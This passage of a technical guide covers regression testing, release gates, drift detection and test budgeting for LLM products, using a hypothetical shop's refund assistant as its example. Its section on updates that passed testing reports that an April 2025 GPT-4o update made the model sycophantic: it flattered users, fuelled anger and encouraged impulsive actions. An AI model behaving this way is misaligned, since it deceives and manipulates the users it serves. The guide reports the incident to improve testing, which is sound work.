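This does not prove that the versions are equally good. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the pass rate runs from about −2.2 to +4.2 percentage points, so the new version could be noticeably worse. If 13% of results differ between versions, as they did here, the shop would need about 10,000 cases for an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point rise in the pass rate.

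Many of the 65 results may have changed by chance. If a case passes 80% of the time, the probability that two runs give different results is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. Suppose the old version always passes 330 of the suite's cases, passes 150 of them 80% of the time, and always fails 20. Its average pass rate is 90%, and two runs of it will differ on about 48 cases, roughly 24 in each direction. A developer who hasn't compared two runs of the old version might search for the causes of 30 regressions, most of which are noise.

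The second run of the old version can also reveal a change that McNemar's test misses. In this suite, 95% of comparisons between two runs of the old version would show between 37 and 59 changed results. The comparison with the new version showed 65, so the new model probably did alter the assistant's behaviour. McNemar's test missed this because it detects only an imbalance between improved and harmed cases, and here the two numbers were similar.

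To find the real regressions, the tester can run each of the 30 newly failed cases another 20 times on both versions. If a case passes 20 times with the old version and 6 times with the new one, the regression is real. If it passes 16 times with the old version and 15 with the new one, the first result was probably chance. The original runs should not count, because the tester selected these cases for having failed. The 1,200 extra runs would cost about $174 at the 14.5 cents per conversation that Barres and colleagues paid.

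### Release rules for each kind of risk

Suppose 40 of the 500 cases test whether the assistant reveals another customer's data. The old version passes all 40, but the new one fails four. For these cases alone, McNemar's test gives p = 2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.125, which is not significant either.

The shop should block the release anyway. A significance test guards against mistaking chance for a difference, but here releasing a version that leaks data is much worse than delaying a good one. Four confirmed leaks prove that the new version can leak, and 35 new passes elsewhere don't make up for that. If further runs show that the old version sometimes leaks on the same cases, the shop has to repair both versions.

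A person should read the four replies before the shop blocks the release, because the checking program can raise false alarms.

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose separate release rules for each category of risk, so that a good average can't hide a dangerous failure. In their example, a coding assistant's database code must pass more than 95% of the tests as well as some mandatory ones, all its structured data must have the right format, and its code must have no security violations. If an update breaks any of these rules, a release gate blocks it until someone reviews it.

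They tried the idea by hand, running 25 prompts three to five times each on seven Claude models. Database and authentication code stayed stable from model to model, but output for tasks with a strict format varied more. One model wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its output in extra data. Either change could make the next program in a product fail, even if a customer might not mind it.

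Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition and that some prompts passed in one run and failed in the next. By the earlier formula for clean runs, a category that passes with 25 clean cases could still have a failure rate as high as 11%.

Larger tests also support separate categories. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva et al., 2025) compared pairs of models on the correctness, quality and speed of the Python code they wrote. GPT-4o was up to 50% worse than its predecessor GPT-3.5 Turbo at including the imports its code needed, and code from the smaller GPT-4o mini ran up to 80% slower than GPT-4o's. Merging a coding model with a general-purpose one reduced correctness by up to 18%. These results show that a newer model can be worse on something that a single score for correctness would miss. They are the worst results from tests of models that are now old,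 so they don't show how large a typical regression is.

### Choosing which tests to rerun

Rerunning all 500 refund conversations at the same 14.5 cents each would cost about $73, so the shop can do it after every change. For coding agents that work on each task for an hour, developers may have to choose which tests to rerun.

*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) first divides a test suite into slices, groups of similar cases that mostly pass or mostly fail together. It then runs one to four cases from each slice on the new version. Using the results and the agent's logs, it ranks the slices by how likely they are to have got worse, so that developers can examine the most likely ones first.

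They tested it on 500 software-repair tasks with four changes to a coding agent:

| Change | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| New instructions for submitting work | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| New format for commands | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

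Three of the changes improved the overall result while making some slices worse. Chance probably explains part of this, because some slices have only five tasks and one additional failure makes a slice count as worse. The researchers used the model setting that makes answers most predictable, but they did not report comparing two runs of the old version. They also formed the slices from the old version's results, and a slice in which every task had passed could only stay the same or get worse.

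Muse and colleagues scored each ranking by how quickly someone working down the list would find the slices that had got worse. For the switch to Kimi K2 Thinking, a random order scored 0.447, while CASPER scored 0.481 after running one task per slice and 0.610 after running four. Across the four changes, CASPER beat random order by 8% to 49%.

Random order is an easy baseline to beat, because it uses no results from the new version. A fairer comparison would rank the slices by the number of new failures in the same sample. The saving is also limited, since sampling four tasks from each of 52 slices already takes 208 of the 500 runs. Testers using such a method should still run every case in a forbidden category, because a ranking can place a serious regression near the bottom.

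### Silent changes in hosted models

A company that uses a provider's model may not know when to retest its product. Chishti and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran exactly as returned fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Code can fail such a test merely because the model adds formatting marks around it. These marks don't matter to a person reading the code, but they can break a product that runs it automatically.

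The model's answers can also get worse when only the system that runs it has changed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises Anthropic's account of one such case. In August and early September 2025, one bug sent requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of Claude Sonnet 4's requests in the worst hour. A faulty server configuration corrupted the output of three models, and a compiler bug affected a fourth model for almost two weeks.

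Users noticed the problem before Anthropic did. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic explained that its evaluations had missed the problem partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". Its privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The output corruption began on 25 August, and Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records on 12 September that the company had found the causes and deployed mitigations. A company using one of these models could have seen its product get worse without changing anything.

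One way to detect such changes is to compare the model's writing over time. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, had models write thousands of invented reviews, news stories and tweets, and measured features such as sentiment and range of vocabulary. They compared the results with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|.

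F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the shares of texts in the first and second samples that score x or less on a feature. For example, if 60% of last month's replies had at most 80 words but only 40% of last night's did, D is at least 0.2.

Dima and colleagues found that simple features were enough to tell models apart. They worked with older OpenAI models and Llama 3, but two versions of one model are probably harder to distinguish than two different models.

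The shop could send 200 fixed questions to its model every night and compare the lengths of the answers with an earlier sample of 200. A gap of about 0.14 would be significant at the 5% level, but a nightly test at that level would raise about 18 false alarms a year. A test at the 0.1% level, which requires a gap of about 0.195, would raise roughly one every three years. Testing several features at once requires a still stricter level for each.

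An alarm shows only that the writing has changed, so the next step is to run the full suite. The model can also change without triggering an alarm. For example, it might begin to accept late claims while its replies keep the same style and length. A nightly run should therefore also include the privacy cases and some past failures.

### Updates that passed their developers' tests

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The update had made the model more sycophantic, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as pursuing human approval above all else. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

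The changed component was the model, which OpenAI had updated with a combination of training changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

The update did well in automated evaluations and in an A/B test, which gives two versions to different groups of users and compares their responses. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in the trial liked it. Users' approval is weak evidence here because sycophantic responses are aimed at winning approval. After the release, OpenAI learned from two days of user feedback and internal monitoring that something was wrong. It now plans to let concerns like the testers' block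 a release even when the test results look good.

Anthropic had a different problem in spring 2026 with Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

| Change | In use | Results before release | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly worse answers, much less waiting | Users found the product less intelligent |
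| Old reasoning deleted once after an hour's pause | 26 March to 10 April | Passed code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and staff use | A bug deleted it on every later turn, so the agent became forgetful |
| Prompt line limiting the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Several weeks of tests without a regression | A wider set of tests later showed a 3% drop |

The tests showed that lower effort slightly reduced quality. Anthropic accepted this in return for speed, then reversed the decision when users disagreed.

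The deletion bug got past the tests. It appeared only in sessions that had paused for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for staff to reproduce. A refund suite whose conversations all finish within minutes would miss the same kind of fault, so some test conversations should continue the next day.

Small regressions, like the one caused by the prompt line, are hard to detect. If the 3% drop means three percentage points, a 500-case suite in which 13% of results change would detect it less than half the time. Anthropic found the drop by removing lines from the prompt one at a time and running more evaluations. The company now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for each model after every prompt change, and to have more of its staff use the exact version that customers have.

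Because the three changes reached different users at different times, the complaints looked like a general decline with no clear cause. Anthropic was able to identify the faults because users reported their problems or posted examples that others could reproduce. These accounts cover only faults that users noticed, so they can't show how many regressions the companies' tests caught or how many remain hidden.

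### Widening exposure and going back

A gradual release limits the harm from regressions that the suite missed. The shop might expand the live trial it used to check its simulation, from 1% of its 2,000 daily refund conversations to 10% and then to all of them, checking payments and complaints before each increase.

The early stages reveal common faults but few rare ones. Suppose the new version leaks data in one conversation in 1,000. Five days at 1% exposure produce 100 conversations and about a 10% chance of a leak. At full exposure, the shop would expect two leaks a day, so it has to keep checking after the last increase.

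Restoring an earlier version also takes preparation. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o, and reduced the harm in the meantime by changing the system prompt. The shop should store the model version, prompt, filter rules, tools and document index as one release, because an old prompt may not work with a new index. It should also confirm that the old version can read notes written by the new one. Restoring the old version doesn't recover money already paid, so the shop also needs a list of every refund the new version issued.

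### Legal rules on modified systems

In some fields, a change can create a legal duty to reassess the product. Under US law, the maker of a medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For software that uses AI, the FDA recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how the maker will test and introduce them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission for each. Other significant changes may still require a submission.

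The European Union's AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change after launch that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. When the duties for high-risk systems apply, such a modification will require a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the requirements. For systems that continue to learn after launch, changes that the provider specified and assessed in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

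Both sets of rules make planned changes easier to introduce, but a manufacturer can't plan for an update that its model supplier doesn't announce. Zhou notes that a significant shift in behaviour may require reassessment, or even notice to a regulator, even if nobody has changed the product's own code. A company in a regulated field therefore has legal as well as technical reasons to ask its supplier for fixed model versions and advance notice of updates.

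## Dividing the effort between whole-product and component tests

Rerunning the refund assistant's 500 test conversations costs the shop about $73, but people also have to write the cases, maintain the staging copy and read the failures. Few companies can afford to run every kind of test at full scale, so they have to decide which questions they can answer by testing one component and which require testing the whole product.

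### The case for component tests

The shop's approval rule is a few lines of ordinary code. A program can test it with 10,000 different amounts in seconds, at almost no cost, and get the same results every time. Ten thousand conversations with the assistant would cost $5,000 at an assumed $0.50 each. Developers also know where to look when the rule fails its own test, but they may need dozens of replays to explain a wrong refund in a complete run.

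Component tests can also reach states that rarely occur in the product. Suppose the payment service loses the confirmation of one refund in 10,000. By the earlier formula for clean runs, a tester needs about 30,000 end-to-end refunds, or $15,000, for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. In a component test, the tester withholds the confirmation and checks whether the refund tool pays again.

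Many faults in agents are ordinary programming errors. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) describes one project with a wrong file path in its configuration and another that mishandled timestamps when it wrote to memory. Developers can find either fault without having a conversation with the agent.

The shop could reuse the refund tool's tests if it later built an app for its staff. But passing the old tests is not enough if the new product has different users, as with the order lookup built for staff.

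Checks inside the product can also reduce the need for language models as judges. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation describes a test of an application at Changi General Hospital that summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up care. The testers first compared the final output with a medical expert's answer. They then checked whether the model had extracted the right facts from the reports, and what recommendation the medical guideline's decision tree gave for those facts. Simple scripts could do both of these later checks. The foundation notes that these checks take more effort and therefore suit high-stakes uses best.

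### The case for end-to-end tests

Only an end-to-end test can show how much money the shop wrongly pays out, as with the three $150 refunds, or whose data a customer sees. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) read logs for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* and found that some agents had booked flights with the wrong credit card.

Installation can also cause failures. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined 705 failures reported by users of open-source language models and concluded that the main difficulties came from the environment, configuration and deployment, not from flaws in the models. A component may therefore pass its tests on the developer's computer and still fail when a customer installs it.

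Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, measured how much separate tests can miss. They asked models questions about images, then degraded the image, the question text or both, for instance by blurring the photo and adding typos. Each question had 40 versions with only the image or text degraded and 400 with both degraded. With two Qwen models, 26% to 29% of the questions that passed all 40 single-change tests failed in at least one of the 400 combinations. About 90% of these failures recurred when the researchers repeated the tests, so chance explains little of the result. Yet fewer than 0.6% of the combined runs failed, so an average score would have looked excellent.

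End-to-end tests can also expose a fault inside one component. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a tool that tests airline, shop and telephone-support agents from the outside. The researchers planted errors in the prompts of 32 agents. The tool detected an average of 28 of these agents, and each round of testing took less than two hours. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, but the result shows that end-to-end testing doesn't have to be slow.

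### Combining component results into a claim about the product

Component tests can support a claim about the whole product if each component guarantees something about its output whenever its input meets stated conditions, and if someone checks those conditions. Software engineers call such a statement a contract. For the refund assistant, three contracts might be:

- Order lookup: for an order that belongs to the logged-in customer, it returns the price in cents and the total of all refunds paid or pending.
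- Refund tool: if it receives both amounts in cents from the order lookup, it handles requests on an order one at a time and rejects any that would raise the total above the price.
- Payment service: it pays each accepted request exactly once.

If all three contracts hold, refunds on an order can never exceed its price, whatever the model writes, because the refund tool gets both amounts from the order lookup and not from the model. Writing the contracts down also exposes a mismatch between dollars and cents before anyone runs a test. But the contracts limit only the amount refunded, so the assistant could still refund a $60 kettle that the customer had dropped.

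Few components keep their guarantees every time. If component i breaks its guarantee on at most a share εᵢ of the requests that meet its conditions, then

probability that the product fails ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ.

For the five components in the earlier example, each wrong 2% of the time, the limit is 10%. It holds even if the errors are not independent, but each error rate must apply to the inputs the component actually receives.

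Conditions on language are much harder to write than conditions on amounts. The model's contract might begin "if the passages contain the policy that applies to this claim", but no simple program can decide whether they do. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) studies whether language models can turn plain-language descriptions of programs into formal contracts. Even for ordinary code, fully checking a contract would require considering every possible state and program, so the researchers evaluated the contracts on a sample of altered programs. For prompts that govern multi-turn conversations, *FASTRIC* (2025) finds no systematic framework for specifying and verifying the intended behaviour.

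Proofs about parts can also be hard to extend to the whole when the conditions are exact. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026) cites benchmark results in which models that verified over 58% of single functions succeeded on only 3.69% of multi-function programs. For the refund assistant, limits on money and access belong in ordinary code, where contracts work, and end-to-end tests are best for anything that depends on understanding language.

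### Covering combinations of versions

End-to-end tests become expensive when components can change independently. Ten components with two versions each have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 configurations. Running 300 scenarios on each, at $0.50 a run, would cost $153,600.

A covering array is a set of configurations in which every combination of settings for any two components, or any three or more, appears at least once. Six configurations are enough to cover every pair among ten components:

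| Configuration | Components that use the new version |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 |
| 4 | 1, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 |
| 5 | 2, 4, 6, 7, 9, 10 |
| 6 | 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 |

Each component uses its new version in three of the last five configurations, and no two components have the same three. Any two components are therefore new together at least once, because 3 + 3 is more than 5. Each is also new at least once while the other is old, because their sets of three differ. Both are old in the first configuration.

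Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, list how many configurations higher levels of coverage require. The costs assume the same 300 scenarios:

| Coverage for ten components | Configurations | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 6 | $900 |
| Every triple | 12 | $1,800 |
| Every group of four | 24 | $3,600 |
| Every group of six | At most 116 | At most $17,400 |
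| Everything | 1,024 | $153,600 |

Each of these configurations contains 45 pairs, so the tester can't tell from a failure which pair caused it and has to switch components back one at a time to find out. Covering every pair also leaves some three-component combinations untested, because any three components have eight combinations of settings and six configurations can include at most six of them.

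### How many factors it takes to cause a failure

Covering arrays find most faults only if most faults depend on few factors. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined this for conventional software in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, analysing 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and comparing them with earlier studies. Tests of all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws in 109 medical device recalls that had enough detail to analyse, and the most complex flaw required four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and no failure required more than six.

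Testing pairs of factors was less effective in planning software for a NASA spacecraft, where it detected over 80% of some kinds of bug but only about half of the engine and interface bugs. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from NIST, the US standards institute where Kuhn works, therefore recommends covering groups of four to six factors. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well when software's behaviour depends on the order of events, as it does in any assistant that holds a conversation.

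There seems to be no published study that counts the factors behind failures in language-model products. The nearest evidence comes from models alone or from average scores:

- Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, in *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, used six orders of the answer options, instead of all 24, to find inconsistent answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo. They did not examine how many factors caused each one.
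- *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that models' failures on questions made from templates clustered on a small set of values, such as particular numbers.
- In Liu's study of five agent components, adding pairwise interactions to the separate effects made predictions of unseen scores worse. Liu also reports a possible three-way interaction, but has not confirmed it with repeated runs.

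Wan and Wang's results are a reason to be cautious about pairwise testing. They treated the type and strength of the image change and of the question change as four factors, and covered every pair of factor values with 25 of the 400 possible combinations. For the Qwen models, these combinations found only 53% to 57% of the vulnerable questions. Starting with the strongest changes found 65% to 68%, and using an order learned from other models' failures found about 80%.

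This is consistent with the idea that most failures involve only a few factors. If the altered image is one factor with 20 values and the altered question is another, every failure in the study involves at most two factors, but covering all pairs requires all 400 combinations. The reduction in tests from covering arrays therefore depends on how the tester divides the input into factors, and language has no natural division. For the refund assistant, covering arrays suit component versions better than customers' wording.

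### What real tests have cost

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, launched in February 2025, paired 17 organisations that used generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms to test the applications, not only the underlying models. According to the AI Verify Foundation, many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, though a few took hundreds of hours. Most testers used a few hundred cases, because deciding what to test left little time to run the tests.

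Computing costs appear to have been small. At $0.50 each, 300 cases cost $150, while 100 hours of work at an assumed $80 an hour cost $8,000. Testers in 13 of the 17 projects had difficulty finding or creating suitable test data, and in four projects they could not trace what happened inside the application in enough detail. The organisers did not ask for the test results, so the pilot is good evidence of how much effort testing takes but not of how many faults it finds.

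An earlier test of Singapore Airlines' search assistant, which answers questions on the company's website, is a clear example of dividing the work. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes the test, which used 2,800 questions. About two-thirds were fully synthetic, and the rest were altered versions of the airline's own. Resaro, the testing firm, first checked whether the final answers contained all the correct information and nothing else, to help the airline decide whether to deploy the assistant. It then measured the retriever and the model separately to locate the faults. Resaro ran each question only once, and recommends several runs in future because answers vary.

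Larger evaluations of agents cost far more. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs with nine models and nine benchmarks, or $1.84 a run. Before they built shared software, setting up one benchmark could take someone a week. They also discovered only after expensive runs that one test scaffold had leaked data to the agent, which made those results useless. Reading the logs of a few dozen trial runs first might have saved that money.

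*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) breaks the leaderboard's costs down by task. Airline customer service tasks cost a median of $0.44 each, close to the $0.50 assumed for the refund assistant, but ranged from $0.01 to $3.61 depending on the model and scaffold. Software repair tasks cost a median of $3.26 and as much as $32. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that testing one agent once on a software benchmark costs from several hundred dollars to more than $2,200. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that eight repeats would raise the leaderboard's total cost to about $320,000.

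Some ways of saving money are unsuitable for safety tests. Ndzomga keeps only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. This removes 44% to 70% of the tasks, and the remaining ones still rank agents well. But it would also remove a privacy test that nearly every agent passes, even though a single failure on that test matters more than the ranking. EarlyEval predicts a run's result before the run has finished, but the refund assistant may do its only harm in the last step.

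Tests for dangerous capabilities also require spending more on computing power. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents can solve harder tasks when evaluators let them use more of it, so a test with a small computing budget may make an agent look less capable than it is.

### What each method needs and misses

| Method | Needs | Main cost | Can find | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
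| Component tests | Inputs with known correct outputs | Writing cases | Faults in one part, including rare states | Interactions, unexpected inputs |
| Hazard analysis | People who know the product | Expert hours | Unsafe actions, even before the product exists | Actions missing from the control structure, failure rates |
| Red teaming | Skilled testers, access to every surface | People's time | New attacks and kinds of misuse | Attacks nobody tries, rates in ordinary use |
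| Simulation | Simulated users, tools that keep state | Runs, checks against real users | Errors that build up over a conversation | Behaviour that simulated users lack |
| Fault injection | Staging copy, control over components | Faults × test cases | Effects of a failed component | How often the fault occurs |
| Ablation | Components that testers can remove | Combinations × test cases | Each component's contribution | Backup safeguards, if testers remove only one at a time |
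| Covering arrays | Interchangeable versions | Configurations × scenarios | Settings that fail together | Failures that need more factors than the array covers |
| Failure attribution | Full traces, restorable states | Reading time, replays | The step to repair | Failures that nobody noticed |
| Retesting | Fixed test suite, old version | Suite size × number of changes | Regressions | Failures outside the suite |

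### Two plans for the refund assistant

Suppose the shop can spend either 80 hours and about $500 on runs, or 800 hours and about $20,000. A reasonable division would be:

| Work | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | 12 hours | 100 hours |
| Component tests and contracts | 16 hours | 120 hours |
| Staging copy and logs, plus simulated customers in the large plan | 16 hours | 160 hours |
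| End-to-end conversations | 16 hours, 300 runs | 160 hours, 20,000 runs |
| Red teaming | 12 hours, 100 runs | 120 hours, 6,000 runs |
| Fault injection | 4 hours, 100 runs | 30 hours, 1,400 runs |
| Combinations of versions | None | 20 hours, 3,600 runs |
| Ablation of safeguards | None | 20 hours, 2,400 runs |
| Replays of failed runs | None | 30 hours, 2,000 runs |
| Retesting | 4 hours, 500 runs | 40 hours, 4,500 runs |
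| Total | 80 hours, 1,000 runs | 800 hours, 39,900 runs |

At $80 an hour, staff time costs $6,400 in the small plan and $64,000 in the large one, several times as much as the runs.

With the small budget, the hazard analysis covers only wrong payments and leaks of personal data, the losses that are hardest to undo. The component tests focus on the order lookup, the approval rule and the refund tool, because a few lines of code there can limit the damage from any mistake the model makes. The 300 conversations come from the hazard list. Singapore AISI advises evaluators with few resources to start with a small, focused sample, so the tester should run about 30 conversations first and correct the test set-up before running the rest.

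A customer-service employee who knows how customers cheat and an engineer who knows the product's attack surfaces do the red teaming together. Fault injection tests five faults with 20 cases each: an old policy, a wrong price, a false success message, a lost payment confirmation and a disabled output filter. The shop can skip ablation because it plans to keep all its safeguards. The retesting budget covers one full repeat after the repairs and 200 further runs of cases whose results changed.

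Even if 300 conversations resembled real traffic and none failed, the failure rate could still be about 1%, or 20 wrong results a day. With such a small budget, it makes more sense to lower the approval limit from $200 to $50 for the first month and have employees report every refund they reject than to run more conversations.

The large budget makes rare failures worth looking for. If 20,000 varied conversations produce no data leak, the upper bound on the leak rate for such conversations is 0.015%, or about two leaks a week at the shop's volume. Much of the 160 hours goes to reading flagged conversations. If the checker flags 2%, someone has to read 400. The large budget also pays for thirty people to check the simulation by repeating some of its tasks.

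Outside testers join the red team, and a program then runs variants of the attacks that succeed. Fault injection covers all seven faults from the earlier table and their 21 pairs, with 50 runs for each fault and each pair. Twelve configurations cover every combination of old and new versions for any three of the seven components. At 300 scenarios per configuration, this costs only $900 more than covering pairs. The ablation tests all eight combinations of the two filters and the approval step against 300 attacks, with a program standing in for the employee. Its purpose is to prevent anyone from later removing a safeguard that only seems useless.

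The remaining runs are for 50 replay tests of suspected steps and for retesting three changes. Each retest runs the old version twice and the new version once on all 500 cases. If the first few thousand conversations keep revealing the same fault, the shop should stop, repair it and add a component test for it before running the rest.
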